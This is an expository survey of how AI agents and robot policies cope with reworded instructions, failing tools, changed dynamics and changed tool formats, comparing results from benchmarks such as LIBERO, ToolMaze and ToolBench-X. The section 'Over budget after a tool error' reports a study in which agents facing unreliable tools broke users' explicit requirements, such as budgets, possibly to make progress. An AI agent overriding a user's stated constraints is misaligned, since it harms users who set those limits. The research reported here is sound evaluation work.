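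### Robots that follow reworded instructions

Most policies that control robots from spoken or written instructions are networks that take in camera images and an instruction and learn to copy human demonstrations. Kim and colleagues tested seven such policies on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated kitchen tasks, and found that rewording the instructions lowered their scores by 22.8 to 51.9 points. Replacing object names with synonyms, such as "cooktop" for "stove", lowered scores the most. In 80% to 96% of failures, the arm left the correct path early enough to suggest that the policy had misidentified the task, rather than just performed the movement badly.

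The losses can't come only from imitation training overwriting what the network knew about language. π0.5, a widely used policy, lost more when the researchers trained only the part that produces movements (39.5 points) than when they trained the full network (26.2 points).

A robot trained by reinforcement learning alone did much better. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO, without demonstrations, to train Qwen3.8-27B, a language model that reasons in text before each movement. They compared its performance with published results for π0.5.

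| Policy | Training | Tasks | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Reinforcement | All four LIBERO sets | 74.4% | 73.3% |
| π0.5 | Imitation | All four LIBERO sets | 96.9% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 | Imitation | LIBERO-Goal only | 97.6% | 71.4% |

The first two rows show the same drop of 1.1 points. For Qwen, a drop that small could be chance with 2,000 runs per condition. But the two policies seem steady for different reasons. When the instruction asked for a different task in a familiar scene, Qwen succeeded in 57.4% of runs and π0.5 in 0.75%. According to Tang and colleagues, π0.5 tends to carry out the task it learned for that scene, whatever the instruction.

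Other work supports this. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) describes policies that barely react to language and often ignore it completely, and *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes policies whose movements stay the same when the instruction is gibberish. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". A modified version of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, still completed 96.2% of the tasks in one LIBERO set, but only 5.4% in LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks start from the same scene.

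A small drop in performance under paraphrase is therefore ambiguous, because a policy that ignores the request is also unaffected by its wording. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) pairs each starting scene with the standard instruction, a paraphrase and, as a control, the instruction for another task. A policy that understands language should behave the same way on the first two and differently on the third. Asking the flight agent for the most expensive flight would provide the same control.

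Tang and colleagues' result covers only rewordings of short instructions. On harder tasks, their robot succeeds only when the prompt describes the robot and the task in detail. The comparison with Qwen also doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because Qwen has a different network and reasons before it moves.

### Why open-ended tasks suffer more

The same rewording does more harm when the robot relies more on the words. If a robot has learned only one task in a scene, it can identify the task from the image. In LIBERO-Goal, the image is the same for all ten tasks, so only the instruction tells the robot which one to do. This helps explain why π0.5 lost 1.1 points in one test and 26.2 in the other. It can't explain the whole gap, because the 95.8% average covers four sets, including LIBERO-Goal. To reach that average, π0.5 must have scored at least 83% on LIBERO-Goal, even with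 perfect scores on the other three sets. That is well above the 71.4% that Kim and colleagues measured. The rest of the gap probably comes from harder paraphrases. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) warns that a single figure for language robustness depends on how the testers built the rewordings.

Tools narrow an agent's choices much as a scene does. The flight agent has to search, hold and confirm, in that order. If an odd phrase leads it to try confirming first, the call fails and the agent corrects itself using the error message. If the user asks instead whether it would be better to fly to Denver or drive, the agent has to decide what to look up, which sources to trust and when to stop. Changing "look into" to "compare" may alter the first search, and therefore what the agent reads and searches for next, with no error message to help it recover. If the new wording adds a 2% chance of an uncorrected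 mistake at each decision, an agent that would otherwise succeed still succeeds 94% of the time after three decisions, but only 67% after twenty.

Open-ended tasks also offer more ways to succeed, so taking a different route doesn't always lead to a worse result. Rewording should do the most harm when an agent can take many routes but only one answer is correct, as with a research question that asks for a single figure. By contrast, most of the 199 tasks that Zhou and colleagues started from require a single correct tool call, so the small losses from rewording them are expected.

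## Tools that fail

In a tool outage, a call returns an error, times out or returns nothing usable. A tool can also fail by returning data that look normal but are wrong. A stress suite needs to include both kinds of failure, because an agent may respond sensibly to an error message and still accept every fare that a broken search tool returns.

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) classify tool failures in two ways. A failure is announced if the tool signals it, for example with an error message, and unannounced if the tool returns something that looks like an ordinary answer. It is also passing if a later call works, or permanent if it lasts for the whole run. The table applies these categories to the flight-booking agent.

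| Failure | In the flight example | What a good agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Announced, passing | Search returns "service busy" and works again a few seconds later | Waits briefly and repeats the call |
| Announced, permanent | Search rejects every call because the travel office's licence has expired | Uses another search tool or, if there is none, stops and tells the user |
| Unannounced, passing | One search returns yesterday's fares | Notices that the hold shows a different fare, and searches again |
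| Unannounced, permanent | Search always leaves out one airline | Checks another source, or tells the user that a cheaper flight may exist |

The agent doesn't see these labels. "Service busy" may be the start of an outage that lasts all day, so a sensible agent retries a few times and then treats the failure as permanent. An error message can also mean that the agent made a bad call, such as one with an impossible date, and then it should correct the call. (A tool whose format has changed also rejects calls that used to work, but that is a change of interface.)

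An agent can't catch some unannounced failures without a second source. If a search tool reports minus three seats, the error is obvious, but a fare of $195 looks plausible even when the true fare is $180. The agent has no reason to doubt that fare unless another tool shows the right one. A test without that second source breaks the rule that a stressor must leave the goal achievable.

### When a booking may or may not exist

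Suppose the agent calls confirm and the call times out. The agent sees the error but learns only that no answer arrived. The airline may have made the booking and lost the reply, or it may never have received the request. If the agent repeats the call, Ana Ruiz may end up with two tickets, and if it gives up, she may have a ticket she doesn't know about.

If a booking request times out, the agent should first look up the user's reservations, which requires a fourth tool. Alternatively, the harness can attach the same reference number to every attempt so that the airline can recognize and ignore repeats. If neither is possible, the agent should stop and tell the user that the booking may exist. A search that times out is simpler to handle because searching twice does no harm.

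Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, make the same point about any tool that changes something. They would advise retrying only calls that just read data, are safe to repeat, or are protected by the system against duplication. Their tests did not measure side effects. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a suite built on customer service and function-calling benchmarks, includes timeouts among its faults, but a call that times out never takes effect. Repeating it is always safe, so an agent can score well by routinely retrying, which would double-book real passengers whenever the first call had succeeded. A better test would let some of the timed-out calls succeed and count a duplicate booking as a failed run.

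### How small outages add up

If each tool call works with probability a, independently of the others, the chance that all n calls in a run work is aⁿ. At 99.5% availability, eight calls all succeed with probability 0.995⁸, or 96.1%, so about one run in 25 has at least one failed call. Retrying each failed call once rescues most of these runs, provided that the retry's outcome is independent of the first failure.

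| Availability of each call | All eight work first time | All eight work with one retry each |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 96.1% | 99.98% |
| 99% | 92.3% | 99.9% |
| 95% | 66.3% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 43.0% | 92.3% |

Real outages are rarely independent. If all eight calls go to one service that is either up or down for the whole run, the chance that they all work is 99.5%, and retrying doesn't help. The last column therefore shows the most that retrying can achieve, and only for temporary failures.

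Testers usually inject faults far more often than a real service would produce them, since otherwise most runs would contain none. Chen and colleagues varied the fault rate for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 402 retail tasks. Its score fell from about 64% without faults to 53.2% when each call had a 5% chance of a fault, 49.0% at 10%, 35.3% at 20% and 21.6% at 40%. They allowed at most five of these random faults in a run and at most two in a row on the same tool. An agent that tried each call up to three times would have got past every random error message, so much of the loss was avoidable. Some of it was harder to avoid, because three of their nine fault types produce no error message and they blocked a tool permanently in some runs.

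Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on much longer tasks in *AgentCE-Bench*. The agent fills gaps in a timetable so that the whole timetable obeys a set of rules. The researchers randomly rejected 0, 10 or 30% of the tool calls that one model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, made on course-scheduling tasks. The model solved 81.5% of these tasks in the main test, which had no injected rejections. It averaged 156 steps per task across the whole benchmark, so a typical run would meet about fifteen rejections at the 10% rate. Performance fell noticeably at 10% and further at 30%, although a repeated call would usually have worked. Yang and colleagues report that tasks with more gaps and more misleading options suffered most, but the evidence for this is weak because the test has only one task for each combination of the two.

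### Errors that look like answers

To compare the four kinds of failure, Zhu and colleagues built a benchmark called ToolMaze. It has 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks, and the agent attempts each task without failures and with each kind of failure. The software sets in advance which step will fail and what false response the agent will get, so every model faces the same failure. The researchers tested nine models with two prompts, a standard one that did not mention failures and one that warned that tools might fail and described ways to recover.

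The table gives the success rates, in percent, for three of the models.

| Model and prompt | Clean | Announced, passing | Announced, permanent | Unannounced, passing | Unannounced, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | – | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
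| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | – | 65.3 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, standard | 42.0 | 42.3 | 18.8 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, warned | – | 48.8 | 24.0 | 9.5 | 6.0 |

With the standard prompt, none of the three reached 10% when a tool returned a wrong answer without an error message. Zhu and colleagues also calculated a recovery rate, the share of runs that encountered the fault and then handled it properly. With the warning, the nine models recovered from an average of 81.4% of announced temporary failures and 38.1% of announced permanent ones. For unannounced failures, the rates were about 28% and 18%. The average recovery rate was 37 percentage points lower for unannounced failures than for announced ones. Zhu and colleagues describe this in their conclusion as a 37% fall, but the relative fall is 62%.

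With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate on announced passing failures rose from 49.0% to 75.5%, almost its clean score, so it could already retry but often didn't. Gemini's success rate on unannounced passing failures rose from 6.8% to 43.3%. A developer could easily add such a warning. But the researchers used it only on tasks with a fault, so they can't rule out that an agent that expects failures will also reject correct results or repeat calls that worked.

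The scores for permanent failures combine the ability to switch tools with the ability to stop when no alternative exists. A quarter of the tasks have no alternative tool, so the agent passes them by stopping, and these tasks should be scored separately.

Zhu and colleagues also argue that as models get bigger, they improve more slowly at recovery than at ordinary tasks. Across six open models, each tenfold increase in size was associated with 17.9 more points of clean success but only 4.9 more points of recovery. This is a small sample, drawn from four developers. Qwen3.5-397B is eleven times the size of Qwen3.5-35B but has a clean score of 42.0%, compared with 41.5% for the smaller model. The trend in clean success therefore seems to come mostly from differences between developers, which makes it poor evidence about the effect of size.

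In the tests by Chen and colleagues, unannounced failures did less harm than announced ones. Qwen3-4B succeeded in 28.9% of runs with stale data and 33.8% with factual errors, but in 12.4% with timeouts and 6.2% with server errors. These figures are rough because one run could include several kinds of fault. The design of the two benchmarks probably explains much of the disagreement. In Bench2Robust, a call with an unannounced fault still takes effect, and only the text the agent reads is wrong. If the agent never uses the wrong detail, the final database is still correct. ToolMaze puts its faults on steps that the task depends on. For the flight agent, a wrong fare on the most expensive flight would probably change nothing, but a wrong fare on the cheapest could determine whether the run succeeds.

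### Knowing what went wrong

In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) investigated why agents fail when recovery is possible. Their benchmark, ToolBench-X, has 1,106 tasks, each with a built-in fault. A program runs each task's recovery route to check that it still leads to the right answer. Of 12 models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite scored highest, at 51.3%, and GPT-5.4 scored 45.3%. The researchers also ran five models on 200 of the tasks with working tools, and the models scored roughly 35 to 50 points higher than with faulty ones.

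They then gave those five models a second chance after each failed run, with ten more rounds in one condition and a short description of what was wrong with the tools in the other. The extra rounds raised accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 points, and the descriptions raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, reached 52.0% with more rounds and 84.0% with a description.

Tian and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is diagnosis. The comparison supports this, since agents could usually make the repair once they knew what to repair. But the description came from someone who knew which fault the benchmark contained, and the agent received it only after the grader had marked the run as failed. A real user's agent has neither such a description nor a grader's verdict, so the gain is only a rough guide to what better diagnosis could achieve.

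The agents' first reactions fit this explanation. After the first failed call, the models called the same tool again in 44% to 76% of runs, and fewer than 12% of runs ended at that point. Both the strongest model and GPT-4o, which scored only 35.9%, retried often. Retrying is the right response to a busy server but doesn't help when a tool always returns the wrong unit. In 48.6% of failed runs, the agent kept calling tools intensively without recovering.

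Average accuracy was 58% when a tool returned the right value in an unusual form, 33% when the tool crashed or timed out, and 26% when the software between agent and tool garbled the call. Some of the difference may come from harder tasks rather than more harmful faults, because each type of fault was tested on different tasks and there is no score without faults for each group.

ToolMaze, ToolBench-X and AgentCE-Bench all tested finished models. Developers now commonly train such models with reinforcement learning, but none of the three studies compared a model before and after that training. Their results show how current agents cope with failures, but not whether reinforcement learning made them better or worse at it.

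### Where the error message appears

The harness decides how news of a failure reaches the model. Woo and colleagues compared five ways of delivering it to 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters:

- leave the error in the tool's response, as most harnesses do
- leave it there and add a sentence of advice, such as "This cannot be fixed by retrying"
- delete the failed call and add a note about it to the user's earlier message
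- keep the failed call and put the note in a new user message after it
- delete the failed call and put the note in a new user message.

In the last three, the note has the same wording and includes the advice, so any difference between them must come from where the note appears and whether the failed call remains in the conversation.

When a tool returns an error that no retry can fix, such as a refused permission, the model should stop and tell the user. Llama 3.3 70B did so 95% of the time when the error stayed in the tool's response. It stopped only 2% of the time when the harness deleted the failed call and added a note about the failure to the earlier message, but every time when the harness kept the call and put the same note in a new message. A smaller Llama model stopped in none of 60 cases when the note was in the earlier message, even when it told the model not to call any tool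 again. It stopped in 59 of 60 when that instruction came in a new message after the failure.

This result comes mostly from the two Llama models that behaved this way. Without them, the average difference between those two forms of delivery almost disappears. For most other models, the larger gain came from moving the error out of the tool's response and adding advice. With the failed call kept and a note placed in a new message, two Qwen models chose the right next action in 56% and 58% of cases taken from real coding sessions, about 34 percentage points more than with the error alone. That comparison changes both the text and its position, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from delivery.

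The researchers built the new-message version into the software that runs the model and tested it on ToolMaze. It raised success on announced failures by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on another benchmark, which has 24 longer tasks. The software had to infer the kind of error from the error's wording, and gave the correct advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's announced errors.

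The same model's score can therefore change by ten points or more between two tests if a developer changes how the harness presents errors. Testers comparing two models should use the same harness for both and report how it presents errors.

### Training with broken tools

An agent can earn reward for recovering from tool failures only if tools fail during training, but too many failures may stop it from learning the task. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much failure training can tolerate. They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which the agent plans a multi-day trip within a budget. In each training run, every tool call had a fixed chance, from 0 to 10%, of returning a message that the tool was not available. The researchers then tested each trained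 model with working tools.

Tool failure rates up to 5% made little difference. At 10%, the model learned more slowly and less steadily, and its final scores were lower on every measure. Wu and colleagues think the failures left it with too few successful runs to learn from.

Rough arithmetic makes this plausible. Before reinforcement learning, the model succeeded on 12.2% of test tasks. GRPO compared eight runs of each training task, so if all tasks were equally hard, at least one of the eight would succeed about 65% of the time. The successful runs that the model had earlier learned to imitate averaged 9.2 tool calls. If each call had a 10% chance of failing, 62% of runs that long would include at least one failed call. If all of those runs failed, the chance of a success among the eight would fall to about 32%. With a 5% failure rate, it would be 47%. These are worst-case figures, because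 some runs recover from failed calls and the reward also gave partial credit.

The final tests had no faults, so they measure only how much training with failures hurts performance when tools work. Chen and colleagues also measured how much it helps when tools fail. They trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on retail tasks in which each call had a 40% chance of a fault, up to a limit. In some runs the agent could recover by retrying, in others it had to switch to another tool, and in the rest it could not recover. The table gives success rates on 402 tasks not used in training. "Recovery notes" are text in the prompt that lists alternative tools, gives rules for retrying and stopping, and records how often runs recovered from each error.

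| Qwen3-4B | Clean | With faults |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 64.3% | 20.1% |
| After it | 64.5% | 26.4% |
| Before it, with recovery notes | 65.3% | 36.9% |
| After it, with recovery notes | 63.9% | 40.8% |

Training raised the score under faults by 6.3 points without changing the clean score, even though the fault rate was far higher than the one that hurt Wu and colleagues' model. The two results are compatible. Qwen3-4B already succeeded on most clean tasks, so it had many successful runs to learn from. Chen and colleagues also mixed clean and faulty runs, introduced the harder cases in stages, and kept the recovery notes in the prompt during training. Each of these could have helped, but it is hard to say how much with only one training run per model.

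The notes alone did more than the training alone. Part of their effect depends on information that a real service often lacks, because the harness updated them after each run with the grader's verdict. On a larger set of 1,339 tasks, notes without these updates still raised success under faults from 23.2% to 37.8%. Plain GRPO training without notes left it at 23.0%. (That set includes the training tasks, so it is a weaker test.)

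The reward also gave no credit for stopping when no route remained, so Chen and colleagues don't claim that the agent learned from reward when to give up. A flight agent trained this way might get better at retrying a busy search tool without learning to tell Ana Ruiz that it can't book the flight.

In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) taught models to recover from tool failures by imitation, without reinforcement learning. They took records of agents using tools, inserted failures, and had GPT-5 write a recovery for each. They then trained four open models on the resulting set of more than 50,000 examples. During a run, their system also looks up the most similar of 55 or more sample failures and follows the recovery listed for it. The table shows the share of failures each model recovered from.

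| Model | Original | After training | After training, with lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 37.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 48.6% | 79.8% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% |

Training added 27 to 38 points and the lookup another 15 to 31. These gains are much larger than the 6.3 points from reinforcement learning, but the two studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues counted completed tasks, which a program checked, while Vuddanti and colleagues counted recoveries, which GPT-5 graded against a list of expected recoveries. GPT-5 also simulated the tools and wrote the training examples, so a model that learned its style of recovery would do well on the test even if real tools behaved differently. The paper gives Gemma's task success as 78.4% in the main table but 87.4% in the text.

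### Over budget after a tool error

A failed tool can also lead an agent to break the user's conditions. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) ran agents on an extended version of TravelPlanner and added service errors, incomplete results and small formatting faults to the tool responses. Another language model checked each step against commonsense constraints, such as whether a plan is feasible, and the user's explicit requirements, such as a budget, a type of food or a rule about rooms.

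Agents met fewer constraints of both kinds when the tools were unreliable, and the drop was largest for the user's explicit requirements. An agent could produce a plan that looked reasonable but went over budget. Jiang and Tang take this as an early sign that agents under pressure break rules to make progress. But the agents may also have broken rules by mistake. If a hotel search returns only half of its results, for example, the agent may never see the room rules. Jiang and Tang's later experiments put goals and rules in direct conflict, so they are better evidence on whether agents break rules knowingly.

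TravelPlanner counts a plan as a success only if it meets every constraint, so an over-budget plan lowers the success rate exactly as much as no plan at all. Suppose two flight agents both succeed in 60 of 100 runs with outages. In the other 40 runs, one agent stops and says that it could not book, while the other buys tickets that cost more than the user allowed. Both agents have the same drop and retention, but a suite can distinguish them by also counting broken constraints and unwanted bookings.

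## Changed dynamics and changed interfaces

A dynamics change makes the environment respond differently to the same action in the same state. In symbols, the transition probabilities differ for at least one state and action that occur in a run:

P_before(s′ | s, a) ≠ P_after(s′ | s, a)

If friction increases, a robot arm can push a cup as hard as it did in training and the cup will stop short of the target. Similarly, a tool for holding airline seats might have needed only a flight number but now require a fare class as well, so the call that used to reserve a seat returns an error.

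A changed tool usually comes with a new description, and it rejects calls in the old format. But the robot isn't told when the friction changes, so it has to work that out from how far the cup moved.

### What counts as a dynamics change

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, split one step of interaction into five factors:

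p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

The factors, from left to right, are the state, the agent's observation, its action, the environment's response and the reward. Only the fourth factor is the dynamics. The state is a separate source of change only at the start of a run, because every later state results from the dynamics.

| Part that changes | In the flight example |
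|---|---|
| Starting state | The cheapest flight has one seat left when the run begins |
| Observation | Search lists the same flights in a different order |
| How the policy runs | The developer stores the network at lower precision, and it picks different actions |
| Dynamics | Hold now needs a fare class |
| Reward | Only flights before noon count as correct |

The last row changes the goal, so by the rule for stressors it makes a new task.

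What an agent sees can change at every step while the environment's dynamics stay the same. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles that move one cell at every step under a fixed rule. If the obstacles start moving two cells at a time, the dynamics have changed. Likewise, seats that sell out during a run are part of the ordinary dynamics, unless they begin to sell out faster than before.

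Many disturbances change two parts at once. An obstacle that appears in front of a robot arm blocks movements that used to work, and it also changes the camera image. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* includes a test that separates the two effects. When the obstacle appeared, some runs kept the camera live and others went on showing the policy the last image from before the change. The results for one policy, Cosmos Policy, were:

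| | Live image | Frozen image |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 97.5% | 82.5% |
| Obstacle | 9.0% | 50.0% |

The obstacle lowered the policy's score by 32.5 points when a frozen image kept the policy from seeing it, and by another 41 points when the policy could see it. Three of the other four policies in this test also did better without seeing the obstacle. A tester who looked only at the runs with a live image would have attributed the loss to the blocked path, although it came largely from the unfamiliar image.

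### Changes before a run and changes during it

Some changes last for the whole run. Others begin partway through, when the agent may already have acted on the old conditions. Neither kind is always harder than the other. LIBERO-Pro2.0 has 22 changes that last for the whole run and 20 that start at a chosen moment, such as just after the arm picks up an object.

One policy, LingBot-VA, succeeded in 56.7% of runs when the object's target location was moved before the start, but in only 29.2% when it was moved during the run. By contrast, timing faults that lasted for the whole run, such as a constant delay or a different control rate, reduced success more than a brief delay that started mid-run and then cleared, as the next table shows.

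| Policy | Clean | Timing fault for the whole run | Brief delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 0.0% | 79.6% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| Anchor-Align | 91.3% | 0.8% | 81.3% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 2.8% | 88.9% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5% | 4.2% | 87.5% |

The two faults don't match exactly, since the whole-run version includes more than delays, but the gap is so wide that duration must matter a lot. A mid-run change leaves the agent with an outdated plan, while a change that lasts the whole run affects every action.

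The benchmark provides evidence more about timing than about physics, because it does not vary friction or mass. Most of its 17 policies learned by copying demonstrations.

A tool that changes mid-run poses an extra problem for a language-model agent. If the agent has already used the tool successfully, for example to hold a seat, its history contains a call in the old format, which may lead it to keep using that format after it stops working.

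### Obstacles that begin to move

Wibowo and colleagues tested all five kinds of change in one simple world, a 30 by 30 grid. The agent must reach a target while avoiding ten obstacles, and it sees only the cells around it. They trained three algorithms for 400 runs and changed one part of the setup after run 250, while learning continued. For the dynamics change, the obstacles began to move one cell per step. For the observation change, the agent's view shifted by one cell in each direction.

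The algorithms were PPO, the related method A2C, and DQN, which estimates the future reward of each action and learns from stored past steps. The table shows average success rates over five repetitions.

| Change | Algorithm | Before | Average over the next 150 runs | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles move | DQN | 95.8% | 80.4% | 91.2% |
| Obstacles move | A2C | 81.3% | 58.5% | 43.6% |
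| Obstacles move | PPO | 73.4% | 45.8% | 40.4% |
| View shifts | DQN | 95.8% | 44.0% | 61.2% |
| View shifts | A2C | 81.3% | 55.6% | 65.2% |
| View shifts | PPO | 73.3% | 75.6% | 90.0% |

DQN was most robust to moving obstacles and least robust to the shifted view, while the opposite was true of PPO. Wibowo and colleagues conclude that robustness to one kind of change is not evidence of robustness to another. The contrast between DQN and PPO is large enough to support this, though results varied widely between repetitions and some of the smaller differences may be noise. PPO improved after the view shifted, but it was still learning at that point and did even better when nothing changed, so its improvement doesn't mean that the shift helped.

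The experiment mostly shows how well an agent relearns. Wibowo and colleagues also report an immediate effect, the difference between the last success rate before the change and the first one after it. But each success rate is an average over the latest 50 runs, so one new run can move it by at most two points. Every immediate effect they list lies between −2.0 and +0.4 points, however harmful the change later proved. A user whose agent no longer learns would need to know how the unchanged policy performs over many runs in the new conditions, which this measure can't show.

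### How testers set severity

Robust-Gymnasium, a benchmark Gu and colleagues published in 2025, provides such a test. Wibowo and colleagues reproduce its results for a PPO policy controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The policy was trained without noise and then tested under random noise of two strengths.

| Noise during the test | Return | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,751 | |
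| Actions, standard deviation 0.10 | 3,790 | 34% |
| Actions, standard deviation 0.15 | 3,072 | 47% |
| Observations, standard deviation 0.10 | 901 | 84% |
| Observations, standard deviation 0.15 | 616 | 89% |

Action noise counts as a dynamics change here because the policy picks the same action but the body does something slightly different. Observation noise did far more damage, but the two rows marked 0.10 aren't necessarily equally severe, because a small error in a joint's position and a small error in a motor command have different units and consequences.

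Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, describe severity more fully. Their software specifies each disturbance by where it acts, which quantity it alters, how it arises, how large it is, how often its value is redrawn, any schedule it follows and the random seed. A tester could multiply friction by 1.5 for a whole run, draw a new friction at every reset, or let it rise gradually. The software can also choose disturbances to hurt the policy as much as possible, which would make the test an attack. (RobustRLlib files noise in the actions under a separate heading from dynamics, so a "dynamics" score from one benchmark may cover something different in another.)

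Different disturbances are not on a common scale, even when they are carefully specified. Chen and colleagues tested π0.5, the robot policy from the paraphrase experiments, on inserting a battery into a computer mouse. At the highest level tested, the policy kept 95% of its clean performance under changed gravity but only 33% under a blurred image. The blur altered the image by only 13%. A brightness change altered the image seven times as much but barely reduced performance.

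Changes to gravity can hurt an agent's performance. In two tests, one with a hopping robot and one with an arm that pushes an object, changes to the dynamics hurt performance more than any other single source of disturbance.

It makes more sense to set severity by what users are likely to encounter. For the battery task, Chen and colleagues marked the level of each disturbance they measured on the real robot. A tool developer could do something similar by replaying interface changes from the tool's version history.

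### Training for the worst case

Robust reinforcement learning tries to prepare a policy for such changes in advance. Its classical form starts with a set 𝒫 of possible dynamics and looks for the policy whose return is highest in the worst of them:

max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of J(π; P) ]

J(π; P) is the expected return of policy π under dynamics P.

Choosing the policy with the best worst-case score can reduce performance under normal conditions. Suppose a fast running policy scores 100 on a normal floor and 20 on a slippery one, while a careful policy scores 80 and 70. The careful policy has the better worst-case score, 70 against 20, but it scores 20 points lower on the normal floor. If one floor in ten is slippery, the fast policy averages 92 and the careful one 79. The careful policy has the better average only if more than two floors in seven are slippery.

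A larger set of floors makes the problem worse. Suppose the designer adds an icy floor, on which the fast policy earns nothing and the careful one earns 10. A policy that barely moves and earns 30 on every floor now has the best worst-case score, but it gives up 70 points on the normal floor. The severity of the changes the designer includes therefore affects how the agent behaves under normal conditions.

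Training a policy to handle disturbances sometimes improves its performance without them, because ordinary training rarely finds the best possible policy for normal conditions. In Robust-Gymnasium, PPO policies trained with noise in the reward earned 18% more than the ordinary policy when both ran without noise. With stronger noise in training, the gain was 10%.

A policy can also avoid part of the trade-off if it remembers how the floor responded to its last few steps. It can then run fast until it slips and slow down afterwards. The simple formula doesn't cover this case because it assumes a policy that depends only on the current state.

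Many practical methods don't solve the worst-case problem directly. Domain randomization trains the agent under many values of parameters such as friction and mass, and maximizes its average performance across them. Another method trains an opponent to apply forces where the agent is weakest.

Chen and colleagues compared 14 robust algorithms with 6 standard ones under 220 disturbances, including many that did not change the dynamics. They ran each trained policy 20 times per condition, without further training, for each of five training seeds. The robust group scored higher at all four severity levels, but its lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the strongest, and both groups' scores fell. The lead may have shrunk because the strongest disturbances lay outside the conditions the robust methods covered, since the formula provides no guarantee outside 𝒫. It could also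 have shrunk because lower scores overall leave less room for a difference between the groups.

Preparing agents for changed dynamics helped them handle such changes. The best results came from methods that varied the simulator during training or, when only recorded data were available, trained on a learned model of the dynamics. For other disturbances, a method's stated purpose was a poor predictor of how well it worked. For example, one algorithm designed for corrupted observations also did best when actions were disturbed.

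### When tools change their format

Few studies have measured what happens when a tool's format changes after reinforcement learning. Unlike friction, a tool's format has no number that a tester can increase.

The most detailed is by Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*. They turned ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores, into a tool-calling environment with 13 tools, such as Go, Take and Heat. A typical task is to heat a mug and put it on the coffee table. They then wrote three schemas, all with the same functions:

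- v1.0, the training schema, has calls such as Go(receptacle="drawer 1").
- v1.1 gives every tool and parameter a new name. The same call becomes NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1").
- v2.0 also merges the 13 tools into 5, and the agent chooses the operation with an extra argument: ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1").

The prompt always described the current schema, so the agent could read the right format before making a call. If it used the wrong format, it received only the message "Invalid tool format".

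The researchers also varied how much help the harness gave:

- The basic harness describes each tool in one line and returns the plain result of each call.
- The middle harness adds a list of the tools that would work at that moment.
- The rich harness also explains what each tool requires and shows which object the agent is carrying.

They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 3,553 tasks using v1.0. Each success earned a reward of 10, and each invalid action reduced the reward by 0.1. They tested each agent with its training harness on 274 other tasks, allowing up to 50 steps per task, and averaged the results over three random seeds. Here are the 7B model's success rates, in percent.

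| Training | Harness | v1.0 | v1.1 | v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Basic | 7.4 | 7.9 | 13.5 |
| None | Middle | 16.1 | 30.3 | 26.6 |
| None | Rich | 29.0 | 26.3 | 35.8 |
| GRPO | Basic | 55.6 | 54.3 | 2.7 |
| GRPO | Middle | 76.2 | 78.2 | 63.6 |
| GRPO | Rich | 77.9 | 74.8 | 53.0 |
| GiGPO | Basic | 81.0 | 74.9 | 33.2 |
| GiGPO | Middle | 83.0 | 83.0 | 37.8 |
| GiGPO | Rich | 86.9 | 82.5 | 69.6 |

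Renaming the tools did little harm to this model, but merging them did much more. With merged tools, the score of the agent trained with GRPO and the basic harness fell from 55.6% to 2.7% (about 7 of 274 tasks), while the same model without any training completed about 37 tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score by 48 points with the original tools but lowered it by nearly 11 points with the merged ones.

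Untrained models of both sizes did better on v2.0 than on v1.0 with every harness, so the merged tools are not inherently harder. The trained agents' losses must therefore come from what they learned on v1.0.

GiGPO, which also assigns credit to single steps, gave higher scores on v1.0, but its agents still lost 47.8 points with the basic harness, 45.2 with the middle one and 17.3 with the rich one. Kim and colleagues conclude that training with an informative harness makes agents more robust to changed tools. The results mostly support this, but with GRPO, the 7B agent lost more points with the rich harness (24.9) than with the middle one (12.6).

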